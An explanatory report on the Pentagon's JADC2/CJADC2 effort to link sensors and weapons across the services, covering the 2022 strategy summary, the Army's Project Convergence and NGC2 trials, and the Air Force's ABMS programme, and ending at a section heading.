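# JADC2 and CJADC2: the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across the armed services

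## What is JADC2, and what did the 2022 strategy say?

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US Defense Department's concept for sharing data among all the armed services so that commanders can find targets, decide what to do about them and strike them faster. The department set out its goals in 2019. In 2023 it renamed the concept Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), with "Combined" referring to allied forces. The concept spans separate efforts by each service rather than a single weapon, network or contract. The Army runs a series of experiments called Project Convergence, the Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), and the Navy has the more secretive Project Overmatch.

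### The swivel chair

Command and control means a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, along with the people, information and communications needed to exercise it. Battle management is the part of command and control that directs activities during an operation, for instance by matching weapons to targets. The US military organises operations in five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). A kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. A sensor, such as a satellite or ground radar, detects the target, and a shooter, meaning any weapon or unit that can act against the target, strikes it.

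Moving data from sensor to shooter takes a good deal of clerical work, which the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, described in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Data from several systems reaches a large operations centre and appears on several displays. Because the sources use different formats or carry different levels of secrecy, analysts turn from one display to the next, pick out what matters and type it into yet another system. Officials call this "swivel chair" analysis. It is slow, and it leaves the data scattered where software cannot sort through it.

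Each service built its own tactical network, and an Army network could not exchange data with the Navy's or the Air Force's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a background paper for Congress. Land, air and maritime commanders each wrote their own plans and often had to coordinate them by telephone. Under military doctrine, commanders planned air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, although a crew already in the air can hit an unexpected target much sooner. Pentagon officials argued that a future war might leave leaders only hours, minutes or even seconds to decide.

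China and Russia had watched how American forces fight and acquired the means to stop them, including long-range missiles, advanced air defences, cyber weapons and jammers. Missiles threaten the surveillance and command aircraft that feed the big operations centres. Jamming can disrupt the satellite links, which the Pentagon had optimised for the Middle East, where its opponents did little jamming.

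### Uber for weapons

Officials compared JADC2 to Uber. The ride-hailing company's software uses the positions of riders and drivers to find the best match by distance, travel time and number of passengers. In the Congressional Research Service's description of the military version, many sensors would supply data, algorithms would identify targets, and software would recommend the best weapon for each. That could be a missile, a jammer or a cyber attack, possibly from a different service than the one that found the target.

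The comparison with Uber holds for the matching but for little else, since nobody is trying to destroy Uber's network. In the Modern War Institute's *A Solution Desperately Seeking Problems*, Maggie Smith, an Army cyber officer, and Jason Atwell, an intelligence analyst at the security firm Mandiant, asked what happens when the app loses its connection. They cited the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when ground modems that linked users to a Viasat communications satellite stopped working, most likely because hackers had sent them a corrupted update. The shared system was a single point of failure, and parts of Ukraine's defence establishment lost their internet service. Chris Dougherty of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told AFCEA that JADC2 was a great idea in theory but much harder to carry out against an enemy able to attack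 satellites, networks and radio links.

The Uber analogy also leaves out the need for permission to fire. Software can find the nearest howitzer, but the weapon belongs to a commander who may have other plans for it, and rules of engagement limit what it may hit. An Uber driver only has to accept the fare. Commanders have traditionally received their authority within one domain, so analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service asked who would hold it across all five.

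### The March 2022 summary

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the full strategy on 13 May 2021 (Vergun, 2021, *DOD Looking for Advanced Command, Control Solution*). It is classified, but the Department of Defense released an eight-page public version, *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), on 17 March 2022.

A cross-functional team, which the deputy defense secretary had chartered in January 2020, was responsible for carrying out the strategy. Its members are generals, admirals and senior civilians from the services, the Joint Staff, the defense agencies and the combatant commands (the 11 commands that conduct operations, using forces the services supply). The charter asks the team to coordinate, develop frameworks and recommend where money should go, but does not give it control of the money. The strategy left the services' own development programmes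 in place. JADC2 would "overlay" them, even though the department complained in the same summary that those programmes routinely produced equipment fit for only one domain.

The strategy is organised around three verbs. To "sense" is to collect and combine data from every domain, whether its source is friendly, hostile or neutral, and to share it through what the department calls a data fabric, in which the data stays in many separate systems and common interfaces let users find and exchange it. To "make sense" is to analyse that data to understand the situation and predict what the enemy will do. This step uses artificial intelligence, and direct transfers between machines replace analysts who move data from one system to another by hand. To "act" is to make a decision and get it to the people who must carry it out. The department tied this step to mission command, an old military practice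 in which subordinates who know their senior commander's intent may act on their own when communications fail or there is no time to ask.

Five lines of effort follow:

- Data. This is the most concrete of the five, with minimum tags for describing data, standard interfaces and common rules for access.
- People. It covers training, doctrine, AI tools for commanders and, in one sentence, new kinds of authority.
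- Technology. It asks for secure worldwide communications with no single point of failure, and for real-time coordination of long-range strikes.
- Nuclear command and control.
- Sharing with allies. The ideal is that every approved partner can see and act on data from every other partner's command systems. In 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department was still sharing classified information with allies over separate networks, which does not meet that goal.

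The strategy also sets out six guiding principles. Information sharing should work across the whole department, security should be layered, data should follow common standards, and forces should be able to operate when an enemy has degraded their communications. The other two are that the Pentagon should develop command systems jointly and that it should do so faster.

Smith and Atwell were a little hard on the strategy when they wrote that JADC2's proposals did not seriously consider resilience. The department had clearly thought about the danger, and even wanted staffs to train with their sensors and communications completely disabled. But it did not explain, at least in public, which parts of the system would keep working in that condition, and this was the substance of Smith and Atwell's complaint.

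### Bundled authorities

On the human side of command, the Department of Defense wrote that new AI tools would create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities" from the strategic level down to the tactical edge. The department did not define the phrase.

An authority is a permission, for instance to fire on a certain kind of target or to jam a certain frequency. Different headquarters may hold different permissions, so a unit that needs several may have to ask several times. "Bundled" suggests granting them together, "pre-approved" means that the senior commander grants them before the fight, and "event-driven" means that they take effect when a specified event occurs. For example, if an enemy launcher began preparing to fire, a captain might immediately be free to jam its radar, attack its network and shell it without asking anyone for permission.

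This moves the senior commander's decision earlier. The general decides what should count as a trigger, perhaps weeks ahead, and someone or something else decides whether the trigger has occurred. If the captain makes that second decision, the arrangement resembles mission command with better documentation. If software makes it, the last human judgement before the shot may be the general's, about a hypothetical case. The text allows either reading, and the software reading is plausible because the text derives the need for such authorities from AI tools.

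No published objection seems to address the phrase itself. The closest is in a Congressional Research Service paper published two months before the summary, which reported that some analysts questioned how much a human would be needed for real-time decisions and whether reducing human involvement was appropriate at all. The paper itself added that commanders might act on recommendations without understanding how an algorithm had reached them. It also recorded the official answer, that the US military intends to keep humans involved throughout the decision-making process. That is a weak answer to the worry about bundled authorities, because a general who approves a trigger in advance and an operator with four seconds to object both count as involved.

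Smith and Atwell also saw the opposite danger. Commanders at a distant headquarters who can see everything on the network may be tempted to manage it all, leaving units in the field to wait while their requests pass through several levels of command. Pre-approval would be a sensible way to prevent those delays.

### Nuclear command, "where appropriate"

The nuclear line of effort consists of one sentence. The Department of Defense wrote that JADC2 would "collaborate and integrate" with nuclear command and communications "where appropriate". It did not specify who would decide what is appropriate, or by what test.

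The nuclear system connects the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, with the forces that would carry out the order. Integration might mean only sending nuclear messages over some of the satellites and radios that conventional forces use, or it might mean giving nuclear and conventional commanders the same warning data or planning software. The president would still make the decision, but shared data and software could affect which options the president sees and how much time there is to consider them.

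Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, made the official case to the Senate nine days before the summary appeared. C4ISRNet's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022) quoted him as "very pleased" that a subset of the JADC2 work was for nuclear command. He argued that the conventional side could give the nuclear side redundancy and resilience. A fuller account of the hearing, which the Los Alamos Study Group reposted, says Richard added that the two systems must overlap "to a great extent", which is much stronger than "where appropriate".

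The main objection to sharing communications between nuclear and conventional forces predates the strategy. In 2019, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that each side in a conventional war has reason to attack the other's command and communications. If those systems also serve nuclear forces, an attack meant only to win the conventional war would damage the nuclear system too, and the victim might take it for the start of a nuclear war. Richard and Acton were describing the same connections. An extra path makes the nuclear system harder to cut off, but if conventional forces share it, an enemy also has an ordinary military reason to attack it.

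Which effect is larger depends on secret engineering details. In *Unraveling Entanglement*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Snyder and Blanc (2023) judged the fears of escalation overstated and the risks manageable, but wanted the Pentagon to give those risks more focused attention. An article in The Nation went further than Acton and warned that linking JADC2 to nuclear command could give computers significant control. Nothing in the 2022 summary points to automating a nuclear decision, but the summary doesn't exclude it either, though one more sentence could have done so. The matter was still unsettled when the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) listed alignment with CJADC2 among the challenges facing nuclear command modernisation.

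### Is there anything here to be held to?

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy* (2022) called the summary "a bit of a damp squib" on the day of its release. The summary gave no costs or dates. It also left out the seven "minimum viable products" that senior officers had been discussing for some time, which were basic tools such as cloud storage for shareable data. Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who directed command and communications for the Joint Staff, gave a few more details the next day. C4ISRNet's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy focuses on approach* (2022) reported that he named two products as priorities for the coming year: a common method for building secure software and an environment for exchanging data with allies. He also said the department had not worked out an overall price.

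Officials also disagreed about what kind of thing JADC2 was. Vergun (2022), in *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control*, an official article of 1 March, called it "a system being developed" to connect any sensor to any shooter. Sixteen days later, the summary of the strategy described it as an approach that "transcends any single capability, platform, or system". In briefings that GAO collected for 2020 to 2024, the cross-functional team added that JADC2 was not a programme of record (an acquisition programme with formal approval and its own place in the budget), had no "singular defined end-state", and was not primarily about sensors and shooters. The team called it, among other things, "the art and science of decision-making", a definition too broad to show whether the work was on schedule. Sharp and Hacker (2023) argued in *Big Centralization, Small Bets,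 and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress* that, without its jargon, JADC2 was the latest of many Pentagon attempts to integrate sensors and shooters.

Secrecy explains part of the vagueness. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed an implementation plan the week the summary came out. The plan lists milestones, resources and the bodies responsible, but it is classified. However, GAO's auditors reviewed both classified and public papers and still found no framework for guiding investment or tracking progress.

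The better defence is that nobody can specify a concept covering dozens of programmes the way an engineer specifies a missile. In 2021 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described the traditional route as spending years refining requirements, gathering "big, big bags of money", and fielding something years later. Everstine's *JADC2 Lead Warns Traditional Authority Would Slow Effort* reports a similar warning from the Pentagon's JADC2 lead that more centralised authority could slow the work and make it more risk-averse.

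They have some historical evidence that fixing the design of a joint network early can go very wrong. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon began a single joint programme, the Joint Tactical Radio System, to replace the 25 to 30 families of radios its forces used. It cancelled the programme in 2011 after spending about $15 billion. The official who cancelled it said the technical challenges of mobile networks had not been well understood at the start.

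Because JADC2 is a concept without a blueprint, the summary can reasonably omit a price. But it should still have included measures of success, such as the share of command systems that meet the common data standard, or the time a target report takes to pass from a Navy sensor to an Army battery. Only the data section comes close, with its minimum tagging criteria.

### From every sensor to twelve functions

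The Pentagon first promoted JADC2 as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", a goal that an outsider could in principle have checked by counting the connections. A senior Air Force official later told GAO that people now largely see this goal as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO describes the concept more modestly, using the phrase "selected U.S. assets".

The 2023 change of name from JADC2 to CJADC2 altered less than it might seem, because the Army and Air Force had already used the longer name in a 2020 agreement and sharing with allies had been a line of effort from the beginning. Margie Palmieri, the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer, said the department wanted to signal that it fights alongside allies "all the time" (Demarest, 2023, *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*).

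The October 2024 document mattered more. It is an initial capabilities document, a type of requirements paper in which the military identifies gaps and possible ways to fill them. The cross-functional team used it to list 12 functions, in four groups, that CJADC2 systems should be able to perform. GAO describes them roughly as follows, where a "course of action" is one candidate plan offered to a commander.

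| Capability | Functions |
|---|---|
| Awareness across domains, services, intelligence agencies and allies | 1. Take in, store, analyse and display military and intelligence data. 2. Compare the people needed in an area with the people available. 3. Track targets continuously. |
| Planning, including targeting | 4. Combine the joint force's actions into one picture for decision-makers. 5. Generate courses of action and select the best. 6. Integrate plans with higher headquarters. |
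| Directing forces | 7. Distribute control and manage authorities such as rules of engagement. 8. Send mission-type orders to subordinates and partners. 9. Monitor whether the operation is meeting its objectives. |
| Operating with allies | 10. Share data with them. 11. Include their forces in courses of action. 12. Inform and direct their forces. |

The list improves on the 2022 summary because officials buying software can use it to check which functions the software performs. It also shows how far the concept had moved from its slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter. Most of the functions concern planning, orders and allies, and none requires that connection. Officials in the military departments told GAO that they supported the document, and GAO called it a clearer target than anything before it.

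The list of 12 functions does little to clarify who decides. Function 7 makes managing authorities a job for CJADC2 systems. Bundled authorities would naturally fall under this function, but it doesn't settle whether software may activate an authority. Function 5 includes selecting the best course of action, but GAO's wording doesn't make clear whether the commander or the machine selects it. None of the 12 functions mentions nuclear forces.

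The document addresses the charge of vagueness perhaps halfway. It establishes what CJADC2 systems are for, but none of the functions, as GAO lists them, includes a number or a date, so a service with one working link to one ally could claim to share data with allies. The classified text may be more exact. But GAO had access to classified papers, and in April 2025 it still recommended that the Pentagon establish a framework to guide investment and measure progress. The department partially agreed and replied that a review process it was already developing would serve that purpose. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in July 2026.

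## How fast did the Army get from sensor to shooter?

In September 2020, at the end of the first Project Convergence experiment, part of the Army's work on JADC2, officials said they had cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The Army had made several slow steps much faster, but the 20-second figure excludes part of the kill chain. The Army does not seem to have published the measurements behind either figure.

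### From orbit to a cannon

The experiment ran for about six weeks at Yuma Proving Ground, a test range in the Arizona desert, and finished with demonstrations for senior officers on 21 and 23 September. C4ISRNET described how data passed from one machine to the next during the first engagement of 23 September.

Satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the images to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. The receiving equipment there was a stand-in for TITAN, a ground station the Army was still developing. A program called Prometheus combined the sensor data and identified targets and their locations. Intelligence analysts would otherwise have searched the images themselves.

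The targets then appeared in the Tactical Assault Kit, a digital map of friendly and enemy forces. New detections went onto the map automatically, so operators no longer had to do "swivel chair" retyping from one system into another. They could also open the image or live video behind each detection.

FIRESTORM, a program that worked inside the map, recommended a weapon for each target. It based its recommendations on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target, the number of other threats and, according to Fox News, weather and video feeds. It also checked that two units were not about to fire at the same target. Operators normally sorted out such duplication by telephone.

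FIRESTORM also took over part of a longer staff process. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) described how a division using the older systems still handled a howitzer target five years later. A strike cell vetted the target, largely by hand. A second group managed the airspace and chose the type of weapon, a third picked the artillery unit, and a fourth directed the gun. FIRESTORM reduced the choice of weapon and unit to one recommendation. It is less clear how much of the vetting and airspace work FIRESTORM did at Yuma.

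In this engagement the program recommended an Extended-Range Cannon Artillery gun, a long-range howitzer. Operators approved the choice, and the gun fired at a target 40 kilometres away. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the experiment, said the technology to remove the human already existed but that the Army would not use it for life-and-death decisions.

Humans still entered the process late. Stars and Stripes reported that in a similar run on 21 September, software had identified an air defence weapon, ranked it as a priority and proposed using a howitzer before a commander became involved. A commander can accept a recommendation like that in a few seconds, but needs longer to question it closely.

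### When does the clock stop?

General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, cited "less than 20 seconds" before the final demonstrations. Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* quoted him as having "some success" at that speed, from satellite to shots fired. *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020) reported from Murray's 10 September briefing that the coming demonstration had to take less than 20 seconds to count as successful. The engineers therefore had a target time and had presumably met it in rehearsal before they showed the result to visitors. This was not improper, but the result is weak evidence of how long an engagement usually takes.

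The accounts also measure different things:

| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray, before the demonstrations (Breaking Defense) | Satellite or drone detects the target | Artillery opens fire | Less than 20 seconds |
| Goal for the demonstrations (Lacdan) | Forces "see" the target | Forces "hit" the target | Less than 20 seconds |
| Run of 21 September (Stars and Stripes) | Satellite spots an object | Howitzer fires | Less than one minute |
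| Officials' claim at the 23 September event (C4ISRNET) | Sensor collects data | Weapon receives the order to engage | 20 seconds, down from 20 minutes |

The goal as Lacdan worded it cannot literally be met for a distant target. To cover 40 kilometres in 20 seconds, a shell would have to average two kilometres per second, roughly twice the muzzle velocity of even a powerful howitzer. The C4ISRNET definition is the most careful of the four, and the period it measures ends before the gun fires.

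The 20-minute baseline is even less reliable. Murray said that taking "tens of minutes" had probably been acceptable in the Iraq wars, but he was counting the time until rounds landed on the target. If the 20 minutes come from that experience, only the "before" figure includes the shell's flight time.

Twenty seconds was also closer to a best case than an average. Developers told Fox News that the time had fallen to as little as 20 seconds "in some cases", and officials told C4ISRNET that it depended on the quality of the network and the number of hops. Each hop, or leg between relays, adds some delay. The engagement of 23 September needed several because the images went from orbit to Washington State and the results had to reach Arizona. In other runs, a Gray Eagle drone avoided some of this delay by analysing its sensor data on board, without first sending the raw data to a command post.

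To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the old process took 1,200 seconds to produce an order to fire, the new one takes 20, and the shell flies for 100 seconds in both cases. C4ISRNET reported that identifying the target and sending the orders took less time than the shell's flight, but did not say how long the flight was. The time to the order falls 60-fold, while the time to impact falls about 11-fold, from 1,300 seconds to 120. If a drone must also spend five minutes confirming the target in both cases, the total time falls less than fourfold, from 1,600 seconds to 420.

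Even an 11-fold gain would matter a great deal. A truck driving away at 30 kilometres an hour covers nearly 11 kilometres in 1,300 seconds but only one kilometre in 120. According to Breaking Defense's 2025 account, forces in Ukraine must move within seven to eight minutes or come under fire. An army that needs more than 20 minutes to strike such forces will mostly hit empty ground, while one that needs two minutes has a chance of hitting them. Faster software would add little beyond that point, because the shell's flight already accounts for most of the two minutes in this example.

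### Two weapons, two targets

Lacdan described the format of the demonstrations as two sensors, two shooters and two targets. The targets were mockups of tanks, air defences and other equipment. Using two of each was harder than using one, because the participants had to track targets at different ranges and angles. But there are only two ways to assign each weapon its own target, and a competent soldier could choose between them without software. Software that matches weapons to targets should be most useful when there are dozens of each, which this format did not test.

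The chain did not always work. In *Lessons learned*, an eyewitness account for the defence publisher Janes, Ashley Roque reported multiple misfires on 23 September and growing questions about whether the network was the single point of failure. Roque wrote that the 20-second objective was "seemingly achieved", but admitted that the rapid events were sometimes hard to follow. This may be the closest thing to an independent timing that is publicly available.

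Prometheus was another weak point. An Army official told C4ISRNET that its accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. This was prudent, but the check is unlikely to have fit within 20 seconds unless the drone was already nearby.

Murray called the equipment "very immature technologies" and said that people were rewriting software every night to fix problems. The network consisted largely of radios already in service. Alkana (2020) pointed out in *U.S. Army Network Cross Functional Team displays full-force network lethality technologies* that it might not resemble the network of 2035, the year in which the Army had set its scenario.

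The Army did not publish its results. Its closing article, *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes* (Koester, 2020), quoted a general who promised kill chains of "seconds – not minutes, not hours", and Coffman's warning that some technologies would not work. It did not report how many engagements the Army had attempted, how many had met the 20-second goal, or how often Prometheus had missed a target or marked something harmless as one. The press accounts do not give these figures either.

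### Replacing the system underneath

Stars and Stripes reported in 2020 that it could be a decade before soldiers at one of the Army's main training centres used anything like FIRESTORM. Less than six years later, in July 2026, the 4th Infantry Division brought AI-assisted targeting to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, as part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new command system.

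At Yuma the Army had connected prototypes for a demonstration. With NGC2 it is trying to replace the network and software that a division uses every day. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers:

- Transport: the radios, satellite links and other connections that move data between users.
- Infrastructure: computing and storage, some of which must work without a connection to the cloud.
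- Data: a common source of information for all the applications.
- Applications: the tools that soldiers use, such as maps and artillery software.

When a drone films a tank, the transport layer carries the video, the infrastructure stores and processes it, and the data layer makes the tank's position available to every program that needs it. An application then turns the position into a fire mission. Previously, the intelligence, logistics and artillery staffs each had their own systems.

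Anduril, a defence technology company, led the 4th Division's version, while Lockheed Martin led a parallel effort with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The 4th Division built up its system in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. At the first of these, in September 2025, soldiers fired at one target using new artillery software, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), and at another using its predecessor, which dates from 1995. During the preparations, users of the old system spent more than two hours dealing with a problem in how it counts days, while AXS was connected before the crew had finished digging in the howitzer.

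Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* reports that crews take under 30 seconds to become "digitally ready" with AXS. This is the time a gun takes to join the network, before anyone has found a target, so it is a different measure from the Yuma figure.

By the second exercise, in November, the division had three guns and an AI model that searched drone video for targets. The team had spent a week training the model to recognise derelict vehicles on the range as tanks. In the U.S. Army transcript *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a reporter asked how much faster this made the path from sensor to shooter. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, replied that it was faster but that he did not have a figure. The test involved a single target whose location the soldiers roughly knew. Joseph Welch, the official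 leading NGC2, said the gain was hard to quantify because it depended on the target and the conditions.

These answers were sensible, but the same reasoning makes it hard to treat the 2020 claim as a general result, since targets and conditions varied then too.

In December, five years after Yuma, 20 minutes was still the "before" figure, though perhaps for a different part of the process. At Ivy Sting 3, an officer in the division's air-ground cell told The Washington Times (2025) that strike decisions had gone from minutes to seconds. The newspaper reported that it had previously taken up to 20 minutes to make sure that the airspace, the troops on the ground and the weapon were ready. The division met 11 of its 13 main objectives, but AXS could not yet calculate some of the fire missions.

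### What happened under jamming

Murray warned in 2020 that an enemy would attack the network and restrict its bandwidth. The NGC2 trials approached this problem gradually. At Ivy Sting 4, in early 2026, a simulated jammer cut one squadron off from the division's cloud. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reported that the squadron could still track the battle and carry out its tasks internally. The soldiers had to find the jammer without a satellite feed and destroy it with mortars. Data then flowed in both directions again.

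The result is encouraging for the design because the local computers worked as intended and the squadron could keep working by itself. However, it does not show that the squadron could pass a target to a distant gun while the jammer was on. GAO also reported that Army evaluators who studied an Ivy Sting exercise in January and February 2026 found the transport layer resilient but "not stressed to the fullest capacity".

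The harder test came in May at Ivy Mass, a full-division exercise. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* reported a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams on the attacking side. Soldiers faced real disruption to their equipment, whereas in other exercises an umpire might tell them they had lost contact. The Army had to simulate the loss of GPS because jamming is restricted inside the United States.

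At least some of the satellite and mobile-phone jamming was also simulated. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes a small device that the Army fitted into vehicles' cables to degrade those links without transmitting anything. Soldiers lost the connection as they would under real jamming, so the device fairly tested their reactions and NGC2's ability to switch to another path, but it did not fully test how well the antennas and radios resist a real jamming signal.

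The attackers did best when they jammed the division only partly. Soldiers suspected jamming and used their detection equipment when communications stopped altogether, but assumed a fault and started troubleshooting when communications merely became poor. This matters for the 20-second claim because an enemy can defeat the chain's purpose just by slowing it and leaving the operators unsure why. Developers are working on algorithms that would let users tell jamming from a fault.

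Feeney reported that accounts of soldiers overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass. The increase shows that soldiers faced much more interference there, and perhaps that they had faced little before. The count does not measure how often they failed to overcome it.

### A division at Fort Irwin

Project Convergence Capstone 6 followed from 20 to 29 July 2026. About 10,000 soldiers took part and tested more than 90 technologies, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’*. Roque counted 34 at Yuma. A live opposing force fought the division across the desert.

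Soldiers in the field found live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. Ellis told reporters that the shared view of where his soldiers were and where the enemy seemed to be "really worked" and let the division fire and manoeuvre faster, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*. NGC2 was also supposed to make command posts smaller and harder to detect.

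Hardware also overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The Army had faced severe heat at Yuma six years earlier, so it had reason to expect the problem. Some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed, and connections failed fairly often. General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the Army would drop components that did not perform, though officials did not name any. The Army nevertheless declared NGC2 ready for more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps in Washington State.

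It is unclear how well the network withstood attack at Fort Irwin. AFCEA reported that connectivity remained strong even though opponents persistently contested it, but that is hard to reconcile with what soldiers told DefenseScoop. Both accounts could be true if the connections recovered quickly, and heat may have caused some of the failures.

The Army also loaded the network with messages from simulated units. But *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reported that the simulation team was still working on more complex network disruption and hoped to have a fuller model of non-kinetic effects, which include jamming, by the next experiment. Ivy Mass remains the better-documented test of jamming.

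None of these trials has a published time that can be compared with the 20 seconds from Yuma. Bailey and Walker (2026), in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, listed a shorter average time from sensor to decision among the goals of Ivy Mass, but gave no result. Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* (2026) advertised a cut "from minutes to seconds" in the 25th Division's trials, but gave no figures. The U.S. Army's official statement after Fort Irwin, *Army leaders* (2026), claimed that NGC2 had shortened the digital kill chain, but did not say by how much. AFCEA came closest, with a time to target "measured in minutes to seconds", which could mean 15 minutes or 15 seconds.

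The Army should be able to give more detailed figures than these, including how long a typical fire mission took, how long the slowest tenth took and how much time was lost when the network was under attack. AFCEA counted more than 2,000 fire missions at Fort Irwin, and Borgeson mentioned over 100 assessors who recorded results on the ground.

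## What has the Air Force's ABMS produced?

Since 2017, ABMS has put one product into wide use, a cloud-based system for North American air defence. The team behind ABMS has also run experiments in which AI software drew up battle plans in seconds. The software can produce plans faster than anyone can check them, so it is unclear how much a human's approval of a plan is worth.

### From a radar aircraft to fifty programmes

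ABMS started as a substitute for the planned successor to the E-8 JSTARS, a converted airliner that used a large radar under its fuselage to track ground vehicles for commanders at central headquarters. In 2017 the Air Force proposed cancelling that successor. Defense Daily reported that the service offered ABMS instead, as a network of many platforms that would share the work of surveillance and command. The network would also replace AWACS, the radar aircraft that tracks other aircraft.

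The case for a network over JSTARS aircraft was good, because a network can keep working after losing a few members, while the loss of one JSTARS deprives a whole headquarters of its surveillance. But ABMS, unlike an aircraft, had no specification or delivery date. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (February 2019) described it as "not a single program of record, but many programs".

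The Air Force then held demonstrations. In December 2019 it passed data between F-35 fighters and other aircraft. A second, much larger demonstration in September 2020 simulated a cruise missile attack on the United States, using target drones as the missiles. Sensors detected the drones and sent the data to a cloud network, where software combined the detections into tracks. Operators viewed the tracks and chose a weapon. An Army howitzer at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico then shot down one of the drones with a hypervelocity projectile, a very fast guided shell.

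The demonstration in which a howitzer hit a drone was impressive, but no unit received a new system from it. Frank Kendall, who became Air Force secretary in July 2021, complained within months that ABMS had not focused enough on fielding measurable improvements in operations.

### What GAO found missing

GAO had raised a more basic objection in April 2020. *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) found that the Air Force had not worked out which technologies ABMS would include or what it would cost. C4ISRNET (2020) quoted GAO's finding that ABMS had no business case and no development schedule. It was also unclear which Air Force offices had authority over which decisions.

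General David Goldfein, the Air Force's top officer, replied that GAO's report was out of date and left out key classified information (Insinna, 2020, *Top Air Force general defends Advanced Battle Management System from critical report*). Secrecy could explain why the public knew little about the technology, but it is a weaker explanation for the missing cost estimate. The Pentagon also agreed to all four of GAO's recommendations.

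By January 2023 the Air Force had defined two products. Capability Release 1 grew out of the December 2019 demonstration. A lead F-35 would identify a target and send the details to a KC-46 refuelling tanker, and a communications unit on the tanker would pass them to command centres on the ground. The second product, Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), would combine air defence data for the commands that protect North America. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) credited the Air Force with an approved acquisition strategy for each, but the rest of the paperwork was patchy:

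| Element | April 2020 | Capability Release 1, January 2023 | CBC2, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Not firm | Written in 2021, now out of date | Written in 2022, but silent on what the first version would do |
| Plan to mature the technology | None | None | Promised mature technology without naming it |
| Cost estimate | None | $246.6 million to 2024, out of date | $338.4 million to 2025, unreliable |
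| Affordability analysis | None | Impossible until the estimate is revised | Impossible until the capabilities are defined |

The original plan for Capability Release 1 was to link the F-22 and F-35 to the ground. The two fighters cannot share information, partly because they have different communication systems. The release was out of date because the Air Force had removed the F-22, which officials said would matter less in the future force. Trouble with the F-35 data links had also delayed the prototypes by almost a year.

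The Air Force had by then allocated nearly $600 million to ABMS and delivered no new capability. GAO attributed this partly to repeated changes in plans and management. In September 2022 the service had moved ABMS to a new office for command, control, communications and battle management, the third restructuring since 2018. Officials said the new office would focus more on delivery.

The office brought about 50 programmes under Major General Luke Cropsey and grew from around 200 staff to thousands. In August 2025 Cropsey was reorganising it again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Big IT Programs Need 'Course Correction,' General Says* quoted him as saying that the command-and-control portfolio had a record of "too much talk and not enough action". He had run the office for almost three years when he said this, so he was partly criticising his own work.

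### What the air defence sectors received

CBC2 is the main exception to Cropsey's complaint. It replaces Battle Control System-Fixed, which the air defence sectors of the United States and Canada used to watch for intruders. According to The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*, it can bring more than 750 radar feeds into one interface. The Eastern Air Defense Sector in Rome, New York, received it first, in October 2023. DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024) reported less than a year later that every sector had it.

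That is quick for the Pentagon, particularly since the Air Force could not say in January 2023 what the first version would do. GAO considered this a serious gap. The officials in charge argued that they could plan each software release from users' comments on the previous one, and this approach did at least deliver software quickly.

It is less clear how well CBC2 works. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* that the Air Force had postponed an operational assessment in the 2024 fiscal year because of "software immaturity". The office expected to deliver a classified report in the 2026 fiscal year. The sectors therefore received the system before anyone had completed that assessment. This may be acceptable for software that changes every quarter, but "delivered" means only that the system was installed.

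CBC2 also does a different job from the one that started ABMS. It helps people at fixed sites defend North American airspace, whereas JSTARS tracked ground forces in a war abroad. The Air Force retired the last JSTARS in late 2023. Blumenstein (2025), in *DAF BATTLE NETWORK 'as lethal as ever,' says C3BM leader*, described the airborne network as still in development nearly six years after the F-35 demonstration. Cropsey said that building an internet-style network between aircraft was "not so simple to do."

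### Six thousand solutions

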